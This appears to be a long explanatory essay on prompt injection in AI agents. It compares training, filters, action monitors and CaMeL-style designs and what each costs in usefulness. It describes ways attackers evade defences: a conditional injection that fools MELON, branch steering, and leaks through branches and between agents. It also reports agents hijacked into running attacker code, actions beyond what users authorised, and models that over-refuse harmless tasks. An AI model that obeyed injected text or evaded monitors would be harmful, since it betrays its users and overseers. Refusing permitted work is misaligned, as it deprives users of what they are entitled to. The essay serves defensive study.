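An attacker who knows how the MELON defence works can evade it. MELON runs the model normally and records its tool calls, then runs it again on the same tool outputs but replaces the user's request with a request for a summary. If the model calls the same tool in both runs, the command probably came from the tool output and not from the user, so MELON raises an alarm. One attack added a condition to the injection, telling any system that was only summarising the text to ignore the command. The model then didn't repeat the tool call in the second run, so MELON raised no alarm. This attack succeeded 95% of the time. Even attacks that weren't designed to evade MELON succeeded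 76% of the time, because some of them happened to work only in the first run.

Many of the successful injections were hard for detectors to catch because they read like ordinary office notes, for example by presenting a deletion as a step that company policy required. A detector that flagged such notes would also flag a lot of legitimate mail. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks, although Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

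On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time. Automated attackers have since improved, and GPT-Red did much better than people in OpenAI's 2026 comparison.

These results do not mean that 90% of attacks on today's products would succeed, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power and gave the attacker useful feedback, such as a detector's confidence score. They also warn against comparing the rates across defences, because they kept the original papers' different tests. The results do not rule out every kind of training either, since the three training methods in the study learned from attacks that the developers had largely prepared in advance. In image recognition, models became meaningfully robust only when the attacker searched for new weaknesses as the model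 improved during training, and then only against the kinds of attack used in training. IH-Challenge and GPT-Red follow this approach.

Anthropic cites the study in its Fable 5.1 system card as a reason not to rely on static benchmarks. The attackers in its coding and computer-use tests refine their attempts as they go, and Anthropic considers these tests harsher than real conditions. Gray Swan has built a stronger version of Shade that achieves high success rates, and Anthropic plans to make it the main attacker in its coding tests. The attack success rates Anthropic publishes for coding may therefore rise even if its models improve.

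Even an adaptive test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as Nasr and colleagues put it, and that failure is stronger evidence for the defence the harder the testers tried to break it.

### What repeated attempts add up to

A rate per attempt looks small until an attacker makes many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

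1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For OpenAI's figures, the formula gives:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.77% (Sol, indirect) | 32% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 0.21% (Astra, indirect) | 2% | 19% | 88% |
| 0.05% (Sol, direct) | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

An attacker would have even odds of success after about 18 indirect attempts against Sol and about 330 against Astra. This is real progress, but an attacker can send 330 emails for very little money.

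Real attempts are not independent, however, and the formula usually predicts more successes than testers find:

| Test | Success rate per attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan in July | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding against Shade | 2.68% | 200 | More than 99% | 68% |
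| Claude Sonnet 5, coding against Shade | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 18% |

As with Claude Opus 4.5, the main reason is probably that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If a model always obeyed the attacker in four of 100 scenarios and never in the other 96, the average success rate would be 4% per attempt. If every scenario instead had a 4% chance per attempt, 100 attempts at each would succeed at least once in about 98 scenarios. With the uneven split, they would succeed in only four, and further attempts would not raise that number. But the clerk's firm has no way of knowing whether its own inbox resembles one of those four.

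An attacker that keeps improving, as one did against GPT-5-Mini-R, is more likely to succeed on later attempts. A formula that uses the average rate for p leaves this out. But repeated attempts also raise the risk of detection, and Anthropic points out that most real attackers, unlike Shade, don't know the details of the system they are attacking.

Suppose an attacker emails the same hidden instruction to 1,000 assistants that run on Astra, and each has a 0.21% chance of obeying it. If the outcomes were independent, about two assistants would obey on average, and there would be an 88% chance that at least one did. But copies of a model tend to make the same mistake when they read the same text. If all the assistants responded identically, the average would still be about two, but there would be a 99.79% chance that none obeyed and a 0.21% chance of a disaster in which all 1,000 did. Real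 assistants would fall somewhere between these two cases, because they would have different instructions and different mail around the message.

### Many successful tests, few recorded incidents

Recorded cases are rare despite these high success rates, although EchoLeak showed in 2025 that such an attack can work on a real product. In August 2026 OWASP published a new edition of its list of the ten greatest security risks for applications built on language models. Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that practitioners put prompt injection first for the third year in a row. If OWASP had ranked the risks by recorded incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the list.

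A simple product helps to explain how both can be true:

recorded incidents = attempts × success rate × share that do harm × share that someone notices and reports

Security tests measure only the success rate. Incidents could be few because of any of the other three factors, or because attacks succeed much less often in practice than in tests.

OWASP says few clean examples reach public databases because security teams work hard to prevent injections, so the count understates the risk. This is plausible and fits the large effect of safeguards in Anthropic's browser tests. But the count would be just as low if attackers had hardly tried, so it can't confirm OWASP's explanation. Practitioners may also rank a risk highly because they spend a lot of time on it.

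Some incidents probably go unrecorded because the victim never notices them, and others may be recorded under another category. If the clerk's firm discovered that its files had been stolen, for example, the case might count as a disclosure of sensitive information, which OWASP ranks second. Coker reports that for this risk, unlike for prompt injection, practitioners' concern closely matches the record of incidents.

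I think the main reason is that few people have tried. Until recently, few assistants could both read a stranger's message and do something valuable with it, and criminals already had easier ways to deceive people. The phishing emails and fake invoices of October 2026 suggest that attempts are now increasing. If so, the low count in OWASP's August report is a poor guide to the coming year.

The harm from each success may be growing too. Excessive agency, OWASP's term for the risk of giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than its task requires, rose from sixth place to third in the new list. Better models may not offset these trends. Astra reduced the success rate of GPT-Red's indirect attacks by a factor of 18, but if attackers made 100 times as many attempts, successes would still rise more than fivefold.

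## What can be guaranteed if the model can still be fooled?

Developers have more control over what a fooled model can do than over how often attackers fool it. Some of the software around a model only lowers an attacker's chances, by repeating the model's instructions, filtering what it reads or checking what it does. Other software restricts the data and actions available to the model, so that some kinds of harm cannot happen even when an injection succeeds. Only such restrictions can offer a guarantee, and that guarantee never covers everything an attacker might want.

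### Reminders, filters and monitors

The simplest measures change only the text the model reads. The harness can repeat the clerk's request after the email, or mark the email's text to make its source clearer. Both work only if the model follows these cues, and the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues nearly always beat them.

Guo and colleagues compared five additions on GPT-5-Mini and on GPT-5-Mini-R, the version they had trained on the hierarchy. Two were reminders that either repeated the higher-ranked instruction after the lower-ranked one or explained the hierarchy in the system message. The other three used a second run of the same model to score the reply for obedience to the hierarchy, to rewrite it, or to choose the best of four replies. Repetition and rewriting made GPT-5-Mini more robust and only slightly less capable. With the trained model, small gains in robustness came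 with a greater loss of capability, and some additions made the model both less robust and less capable.

The difference may arise because the trained model gives fewer bad replies for a rewriter to repair. Suppose a rewriter repairs half of all bad replies but spoils 4% of good ones. If 84% of replies are good before rewriting, roughly GPT-5-Mini's average, the rewriter adds 8 percentage points and takes away 3.4. If 94% are good, as with the trained model, it adds 3 points and takes away 3.8, so the model would do better without the rewriter.

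However, a test with fixed attacks can understate a monitor's value. The output monitor slowed the attacker that trained against GPT-5-Mini-R, probably because the attacker had to get one text past both the model and the monitor.

Filters look for attacks in the incoming text, and their scores depend heavily on the test. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites a detector called Attention Tracker, which separated attacks from clean text perfectly on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of attacks on another one. Attackers who adapted only the separator in front of the injected text got past it every time.

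Legitimate instructions are a problem for filters too. *AgentDyn* (2026) is a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks in which agents need helpful instructions from third parties. Two filters, ProtectAI and PIGuard, had difficulty distinguishing these instructions from attacks, and agents using the filters completed almost none of the tasks.

### Checking actions instead of text

A monitor can also judge what the agent is about to do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has used such a monitor by default on most plans since August 2026, in a setting called auto mode. A classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in a study where paid testers blocked 13.6%. On synthetic attacks from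 Apollo Research, a safety organisation, the classifier missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

The results for prompt injection look even better. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, made 720 attempts, and none succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But with the monitor switched off, only 0.09% succeeded on average, so this test shows little about what the monitor adds. The attackers had also refined their texts against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

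An attacker who concentrates on one target can succeed much more often. The security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to execute an attacker's code in up to 80% of his attempts, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. He started with a request to summarise a web page. Anthropic told him the behaviour was working as designed.

In Google's Chrome browser, the monitor is a separate model called the User Alignment Critic, which sees only the metadata of each proposed action and can veto any that do not fit the user's goal, according to Google Cloud. Text on a hostile web page therefore cannot reach the critic directly, although the critic may still approve a harmful action whose metadata looks ordinary. Google says its mix of defences should make attacks "difficult and costly", so the aim is to deter attackers. Chrome also confines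 the agent to sites relevant to the task, a limit that does not depend on recognising the attack.

### Separating the plan from the email

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, builds limits of this kind into the whole agent. Willison explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). CaMeL builds on the Dual LLM pattern he proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and uses tools while another reads untrusted text.

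When the clerk asks for a summary of today's invoices, the planning model sees the request but none of the emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

```
emails = read_inbox(day="today")
summary = reader("Summarise the invoices", emails)
show_clerk(summary)
```

An interpreter, ordinary software with no language model inside, runs the program line by line. The reader, a second model with no tools, may well be fooled by the hidden request to forward the firm's files, but it can only return text, which the interpreter stores as "summary". No line of the program sends anything, and the planner never receives the summary, so the attacker cannot use it to make the planner add a line that does.

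The fixed program is enough here because the task involves no sending. Suppose the clerk instead asks the assistant to send a purchase order to the address given in the supplier's email:

```
invoice = find_email(sender="supplier")
address = reader("Find the address for documents", invoice)
order = open_file("purchase order")
send_mail(to=address, attachment=order)
```

The hidden text can now make the reader return the attacker's address, so the file goes to the wrong person even though the program runs exactly as written. Willison's 2023 design had this weakness, which he learned about from the CaMeL paper.

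CaMeL addresses it by attaching tags to every value. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. The address would carry a tag showing that it came from the supplier's email, and the purchase order a tag listing its permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that inspects the tags and allows or denies the call. For sending mail, the policy might be:

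allow if the recipient is a permitted reader of the attachment; otherwise ask the clerk.

The attacker's address is not on the list, so the interpreter stops and asks the clerk for approval. It would do the same for the supplier's real address unless someone had already added it. Someone also has to write and maintain these policies, and a clerk who gets too many requests may start approving everything.

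### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define the guarantee exactly. It has two parts. Let P be the program that the planner writes from the clerk's request and other trusted information. Let Paths(P) be the set of all sequences of tool calls that P allows. Then, for any untrusted text d,

the sequence of tool calls made when d is present ∈ Paths(P).

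Control-flow integrity means that an email can influence which of the program's existing branches the interpreter takes, but cannot add a branch. A tool call also runs only if the policy permits it.

Both parts hold even if the attacker chooses every word the reader returns, so a new wording cannot break the guarantee, though it might defeat a trained model or a filter. In tests on AgentDojo, the simulated office benchmark, no attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

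The guarantee holds only if the interpreter works correctly, the policies forbid the right things, and the trusted inputs are trustworthy. If the clerk pastes the supplier's email into the request, the planner treats the hidden text as the clerk's own words. Narisetty and colleagues expect real deployments to fail most often when the software first classifies text as trusted or untrusted.

### What an attacker can still do

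A model that reads untrusted text can still be fooled into writing a false summary, for example one with the attacker's bank details. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL explicitly excludes attacks that affect only text.

An attacker can also supply a wrong value that the policy permits. If the clerk asks the assistant to forward "the invoice that the supplier mentions" to the accounts department, hidden text could make the reader pick a different invoice. The department is allowed to see both invoices, so a policy about who can see them would not stop the mistake.

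Payments need a stricter policy. Nikolaou and colleagues propose a rule that forbids any transfer whose recipient or amount depends on untrusted text. Their system, CaMeLoT, can check rules like this against the planner's program before any tool runs, whereas CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it. CaMeLoT can also check rules about the whole program, for example that approval must come before a certain action. But the transfer rule would block every payment based on an invoice, including legitimate ones. To avoid this, the clerk could name the supplier, and the program could take the account number and amount from the firm's own records.

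Policies are harder to write for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. A call to send mail has a clear meaning, but a click at a certain position might open a menu or delete a file. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted the design to such agents in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. Since the planner cannot see the screen, it has to prepare for many possible screens. Its programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for CaMeL's AgentDojo programs.

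An attacker can exploit those branches. In one attack, Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The program already included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the fake one and landed on the attacker's website. The agent never left its plan, so control-flow integrity held. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, and their defences against it are only probabilistic.

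Secrets can also leak through a program's choices. Suppose a program contains these lines:

```
high = False
if salary > 100000:
    high = True
```

If the salary is lower, the last line never runs. An interpreter that tags only the values it changes would then leave "high" without the salary's tag, even though it reveals something about the salary. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies such a gap in CaMeL's tracking. FIDES, a similar system, deliberately does not track secrets through such branches. It can also let yes-or-no values past a policy on the grounds that each has little influence, although its developers left this option off in their tests. Each leak may reveal only one bit, but many together can reveal more, just as a series of yes-or-no answers can narrow down a salary.

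### When one protected agent calls another

Protecting each agent separately does not necessarily protect a group of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents running GPT-5.2: a coordinator, an agent that read a database and an agent that sent notifications. They asked it to send a colleague a Slack message summarising the job applicants. They had planted an instruction in the database to send the applicants' data to an outside email address.

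The coordinator and the database agent followed the same plans as they did without the attack. But the coordinator's program inserted the summary, which now contained the planted instruction, into its request to the notification agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as its user's words and wrote a program with an extra line that emailed the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the agents without policies, but a policy based on tags would probably have missed the attack anyway, because the address looked as if the user had typed it. A fixed list of approved addresses would have stopped the attack.

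He and colleagues found the same fault in ordinary coding agents, where delegated text is tagged as coming from a user. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, the fault is general: any hierarchy of two or more agents lacks control-flow integrity as a whole if one of its tools returns untrusted text.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values to the next agent separately, much like a parameterised query. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. An attack aimed at the gap between agents worked even with CaMeL in each agent, so the 0.2% rate doesn't show that protecting each agent is enough.

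### Simpler designs for narrower jobs

An assistant with a narrow job may not need a custom interpreter. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six designs, all meant to ensure that untrusted text an agent has read cannot trigger any action with harmful consequences. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can give reliable guarantees, so each design restricts what the agent can do.

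| Pattern | How an assistant would use it | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Choose from a fixed list, such as "open today's invoices", and never read the results | Nothing through the emails, since the model does not read them |
| Plan, then execute | Fix the list of tool calls before opening any email | Change what goes into those calls, such as the text of a message |
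| Map-reduce | Have a separate model call judge whether each file is an invoice, answering only yes or no | Get a file wrongly accepted as an invoice |
| Dual LLM | Let the planner handle untrusted text only through placeholders | Change the value behind a placeholder |
| Code, then execute | Write the plan as a program, as CaMeL does | Change values within the program, unless a policy prevents it |
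| Context minimisation | Turn the user's request into a database query, then delete the request before writing the answer | Influence the query |

Map-reduce suits tasks such as collecting this month's invoices and sending them to the accounts department. If a single model read all the files, instructions in one malicious file could make it open others and send their contents to the attacker. Map-reduce uses a separate call for each file, so a malicious file can at most be accepted as an invoice, which the attacker could also achieve by submitting a real invoice.

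Context minimisation protects against the user rather than a third party. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and try to talk it into a large discount. The model turns the request into a search of current offers. The harness then deletes the customer's message, and the model writes its reply from the search results alone, so the customer's attempt at persuasion cannot influence the reply.

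### Which permissions to combine

Developers can also reduce the danger by limiting which permissions an agent holds at the same time. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker needs all three to steal data by injection. This rule helps people who connect ready-made tools to an assistant, since they cannot redesign the assistant but can leave a tool out.

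Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other kinds of damage. It lists three properties:

- [A] The agent processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent may have at most two of these properties in one session, unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. The clerk's assistant breaks the rule if it reads strangers' emails, opens company files and sends mail to any address without supervision. A permitted version reads the same emails and files but sends mail only to trusted recipients, or only after the clerk has checked the draft. An agent can also change its permissions during a session. For example, it might research a supplier on the web with no access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens company files.

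Meta acknowledges that an agent can satisfy the rule and still give false information. The rule also works only if the developer knows every way data can leave, and the developers of several products have missed some. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* collects examples from 2026. Microsoft let its Copilot Cowork agent email its own user without approval, and those emails could leak data to an attacker by loading images from outside servers. Anthropic limited one of Claude's tools to links that it had already seen, but a researcher built a website with a separate link for each letter of the alphabet, and the links Claude followed spelled out private details about the user. Anthropic has since fixed this flaw.

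ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal accounts in June 2026, closes many of these exits at once. It disables agent mode and deep research and limits web browsing to stored copies of pages. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, browsing then sends no live requests outside the company's network. Willison approves because the restrictions do not rely on a model's judgement. He also infers from the setting's existence that ChatGPT's ordinary settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

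Even Lockdown Mode offers no full guarantee. OpenAI's help page for the setting, *Lockdown Mode*, warns that data may still leak through connected apps or unforeseen combinations of features. Injections can still reach the model, and one hidden in an uploaded file could make an answer wrong. The setting does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

### Adding limits to an existing agent

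CaMeL requires developers to rebuild their agent around its interpreter. Progent, also from 2025, instead checks an existing agent's tool calls against rules about permitted tools and arguments. Its developers report that it cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. But a language model writes the rules and can loosen them after reading a tool's output, so attackers could try to use that output to weaken the rules.

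Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company, tried to exploit this by presenting the malicious action as a routine step that had already been approved. In tests with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The disguised attack succeeded no more often, at 2.6%. They call this weak evidence, because they wrote the attack by hand and its milder wording may have made the agent less likely to obey. They also point out that most tests of such systems use fixed lists of attacks, which had made the 12 defences studied by Nasr and colleagues look strong. Better wording cannot break CaMeL's control-flow guarantee, but a determined attacker could still look for a careless policy, a useful branch or a leak.

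Limits on tool calls may achieve little if one tool can do almost anything, because a rule that lets an agent run the commands it needs may also let it run the commands an attacker wants. *INFUSE* (2026) tested agents that work through a command line, where a single tool can read files, delete them or send them elsewhere. It compared each of two defences (Progent and a simplified gate based on CaMeL) with no defence, using five models and 200 combinations of attack and task. In nine of the ten comparisons, the defence made no measurable difference to the attack success rate. *INFUSE* limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, which did not include CaMeL's full interpreter.

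### Which tasks can be contained

These designs meet the containment standard for part of the clerk's problem. An assistant that summarises invoices under a fixed plan cannot forward the firm's files, whatever the email contains. The flaw remains, because the model that reads the email may be as easy to fool as before. The approach suits jobs in which the user's request determines the steps and each tool has a clearly defined function, such as sending a report to a known colleague.

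CaMeL works badly when the agent has to choose its next step based on what it has just found. All of *AgentDyn*'s tasks require this, and they average about seven steps. CaMeL lost much of its usefulness on them. *AutoDojo* (2026) notes that CaMeL's reported results on that benchmark were zero for every model, for both completed tasks and successful attacks, so its security there had no practical value.

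The hardest tasks are those in which a stranger's text is supposed to decide what happens. "If this email is a meeting request, add it to my calendar" is manageable, because the planner can write that branch in advance. An attacker can then add a false meeting to the calendar but cannot make the assistant send a file. The planner cannot write the steps in advance for "Do whatever Maria's email asks", because they are in an email it is not allowed to read. Foerster and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation of such designs. If the developer lets the planner read the email, the system loses control-flow integrity. If the clerk approves each action instead, safety depends on the clerk's judgement, and the attacker can try to deceive the clerk too.

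## What does robustness cost in usefulness?

A developer could protect the clerk's assistant from hidden requests by making it ignore every instruction in every document. But the assistant then couldn't follow a recipe, install software from a project's setup file or act on a request that a colleague had forwarded. Instructions from third parties are often useful. *AgentDyn* gives the example of a checkout page that tells the customer to log in first, where an agent that ignores the instruction can't complete the purchase.

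A defence that makes a model warier of such text is therefore likely to cost something. For the clerk, the cost could take several forms:

- Over-refusal: the assistant won't summarise a genuine invoice because it contains the word "override".
- Weaker answers: it writes the summary, but less well than before.
- Tasks made impossible: it can't pay any invoice, because a policy forbids payments that depend on an email.
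- Delay and expense: extra checks make each answer slower and dearer.
- Human approvals: the clerk has to confirm each step.

### Refusals and weaker answers

OpenAI's IH-Challenge training, which rewarded GPT-5-Mini for keeping to higher-ranked rules under attack, did not harm the model's performance in science or mathematics, but made it slightly worse at ordinary conversation. Guo and colleagues report that it scored 0.83 both before and after training on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and that its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose from 0.93 to 0.94. On questions typical of ChatGPT's users, its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a score meant to reflect users' preferences in style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The researchers had mixed some ordinary tasks into the training to limit such losses.

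A bigger danger is that the model learns to refuse whatever looks like an attack. Some IH-Challenge tasks, such as those with a password that isn't confidential, penalise this. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, average robustness rose from 0.941 to 0.957, but helpfulness in safety-sensitive conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613. The score for handling harmless requests that resemble attacks also fell, from 0.950 to 0.831, so a developer who measured only robustness would have chosen the less useful model.

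Bolliger and Jäger, who trained Llama-3.1-8B on five ranks, measured refusals of harmless requests alongside obedience to the hierarchy:

| Version of the model | Conflicts in which it followed the higher rank | Harmless requests it refused |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.5% | 4.4% |
| Ordinary preference training | 81.4% | 12.0% |
| Extra weight for distance between ranks | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The same, without source vectors | 67.7% | 57.6% |
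| Extra weight for distance and for the victim's rank | 83.8% | 5.7% |

The untrained model's 4.4% refusal rate is misleading, because it gave no answer to 44% of the harmless requests. Removing the source vectors changed obedience only slightly but made the model refuse 57.6% of harmless requests. Bolliger and Jäger suggest that this model could detect that a prompt had several parts but not the rank of each, so it refused by default.

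Other defences teach models to rely on cruder cues. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. Llama 3 with StruQ training, which teaches a model to ignore instructions in data, refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. The original model refused 4% of the second questions. Attacks in the training data often came late in the prompt, which is probably why the model learned to treat whatever came last as suspect. Inserting a single word common in attacks, such as "sudo" or "override", raised false refusals by up to 50% in some defended models. These are older models and training methods, but a test that measured only resistance to attacks would have missed the fault.

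An agent can also start a task but stop too early. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to change a password and to finish without further help. The original model finds the verification code through its tools and completes the change, but the defended model stops and asks the user for the code. Training had repeatedly penalised it for following injected directions in tool outputs and had given it much less practice at following legitimate ones.

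The newest models can also be too cautious. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless office tasks adapted from AgentDojo. It completed 69% of these tasks with CaMeL off, so at least some of the refusals must have happened with CaMeL on. The researchers suspect that the model associated AgentDojo, a well-known security test, with attacks. If so, it would probably refuse less in a real office.

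### Tasks that a fixed plan cannot finish

CaMeL, which writes the plan before any model reads an email, can make a task impossible without anyone deciding to refuse it. Estimates of this cost vary widely:

| Test | Comparison | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, original results | No defence, then CaMeL | 84%, then 77% |
| AgentDojo banking tasks, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL with policies off, then on | 67%, then 38% |
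| AssetOpsBench, average of five models | No defence, then CaMeL in each agent | A fall of 21.6 percentage points |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | No defence, then CaMeL | 53%, then 0% |

The choice of tasks explains much of the variation. According to *AgentDyn*, only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan as it goes, while all of *AgentDyn*'s do. AgentDojo therefore suits CaMeL much better than *AgentDyn* does.

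The banking result, from *The LLMbda Calculus*, shows how policies that decide which tool calls may run reduce usefulness. In several tasks, the agent must read a file and then act on what it says, for example by paying a bill. A policy that stops untrusted text from influencing payments blocks these tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks shared among several agents, without restrictive policies, so their figure mainly reflects the difficulty of planning in advance. The loss was smaller for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, at 13.4 points. Better models may therefore reduce the loss from planning in advance, but they can't complete tasks that a policy blocks.

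*SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival to CaMeL, reports a larger loss of usefulness on the full set of AgentDojo tasks. None of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The test used an adapted version of CaMeL's published code, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

A low attack success rate can hide a loss of usefulness, since an agent that does nothing resists every attack. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined CaMeL runs with MiniMax-M2.7 and found that much of the low attack success rate came from runs in which the user's task also failed. Often the program was valid but left out a step the task needed.

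Filters can fail in a similar way. PromptGuard2 discards a tool's whole output if it flags an injection. In *AgentDyn*'s tests with GPT-4o, the agent with this filter completed 60% of tasks when nobody attacked, but 21% under attack. Without the filter, it completed 56% under attack. If the clerk used such a filter, a stranger could stop the assistant from reading a genuine invoice by adding one suspicious sentence to it. The attacker could disrupt the firm's work this way without stealing anything.

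### Extra computing and tired approvers

Companies usually charge for language models by the token, so checks that reread the input add expense as well as delay. Foerster and colleagues measured the extra tokens that two protected designs needed for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The overhead was 1.88 times the undefended agent's usage for their version of CaMeL and 29.6 times for their version of FIDES, which calls the planner again with the full history at every step. Adding a check in which several models compare their readings of the screen brought the CaMeL version's total to 6.57 times. The added cost may be pennies for a short email task, but it would be noticeable for a firm that processes thousands of invoices.

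People soon stop reading the requests when they are asked to approve each action, so human approval isn't a simple way to avoid the drawbacks of technical defences. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, though that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. Better evidence comes from the company's study of paid testers, in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request partway through each session. The testers caught only 13.6% of these commands. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

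The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than the clerk would have. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these approvals with an automatic monitor. Even so, the drop within sessions suggests that each extra request makes the next one less useful as a safeguard. Many users also avoid the requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

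People pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions. They may just dislike many of the plans, but asking the clerk to approve a few important steps is probably safer than asking about every step.

### Rare attacks and frequent false alarms

Filters face a problem of arithmetic when attacks are rare. Suppose that the clerk's firm receives 10,000 documents, of which 10 are malicious. A filter catches 90% of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Then

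attacks stopped = 10 × 0.90 = 9
harmless documents blocked = 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100
share of alarms that are real = 9 ÷ (9 + 100) ≈ 8%

About 11 in 12 of the filter's alarms are false, even though the filter sounds accurate. A clerk who checks them will usually find nothing wrong, and may start releasing flagged documents without reading them. For half of the alarms to be real, the filter would have to flag only about 0.09% of harmless documents, or one in 1,100.

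Developers can usually reduce false alarms by accepting more missed attacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a two-stage monitor. A fast filter judges each action and tends to block when in doubt, and a slower check reconsiders the actions it blocks. On 10,000 real actions by the company's employees, the slower check cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

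Those 52 actions came from an overeager agent, not an attacker, but the rates can illustrate the choice. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous:

| Monitor | Dangerous actions stopped, on average | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 9.3 of 10 | 849 |
| Fast filter and second check | 8.3 of 10 | 40 |

The second check lets through about one more dangerous action but avoids about 800 false alarms, so it is worth using if a missed action does less harm than roughly 780 false alarms. In Claude Code, a false alarm usually leads to a single retry, because the agent receives the reason for the block and tries another approach. The monitor calls in a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm would do more harm if it stopped the whole job.

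### Is there a fixed exchange rate?

Greater robustness doesn't seem to require a fixed loss of usefulness, so better methods may let developers gain one without giving up as much of the other. Training on the IH-Challenge dataset made GPT-5-Mini more robust and also raised its score on the dataset's own over-refusal tasks from 0.79 to 1.00, though part of that second gain came from practising similar tasks during training. TensorTrust, a set of password tasks from an online game, is a fairer check. Robustness there rose from 0.86 to 0.94 against the system message's rules and from 0.76 to 0.91 against the developer's, while the over-refusal score fell only from 0.91 to 0.90.

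Filters differ just as much in how far they reduce usefulness. *CT0* (2026) compared guards for an agent on 32 AgentDojo tasks, with two fixed attacks on each. Without a guard, the agent completed 23 harmless tasks and 16 of 64 attacks succeeded. One guard reduced successful attacks to four, but the agent completed only 13 tasks. With another guard, two attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks. The test is small, but it shows that a crude guard can stop fewer attacks than a better one while also blocking more harmless work.

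Dhouib and colleagues designed their training method, RAISED, to avoid teaching the model to distrust every tool output. A frozen copy of the model first completes a task from clean tool outputs. A second copy then sees the same task, sometimes with an injection added, and learns to give each next word the probability that the frozen copy gave it:

new model's probabilities, with the injection ≈ old model's probabilities, without it

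Many of the practice tasks require the agent to follow a genuine instruction in a tool output. The old model follows that instruction, so the new one learns to follow it too, while ignoring the injection beside it. The table compares the method's results on AgentDojo with those of SecAlign++, the preference training behind Meta SecAlign. Both methods were applied to the open model Gemma-4-12B.

| Version | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
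|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% |
| RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% |

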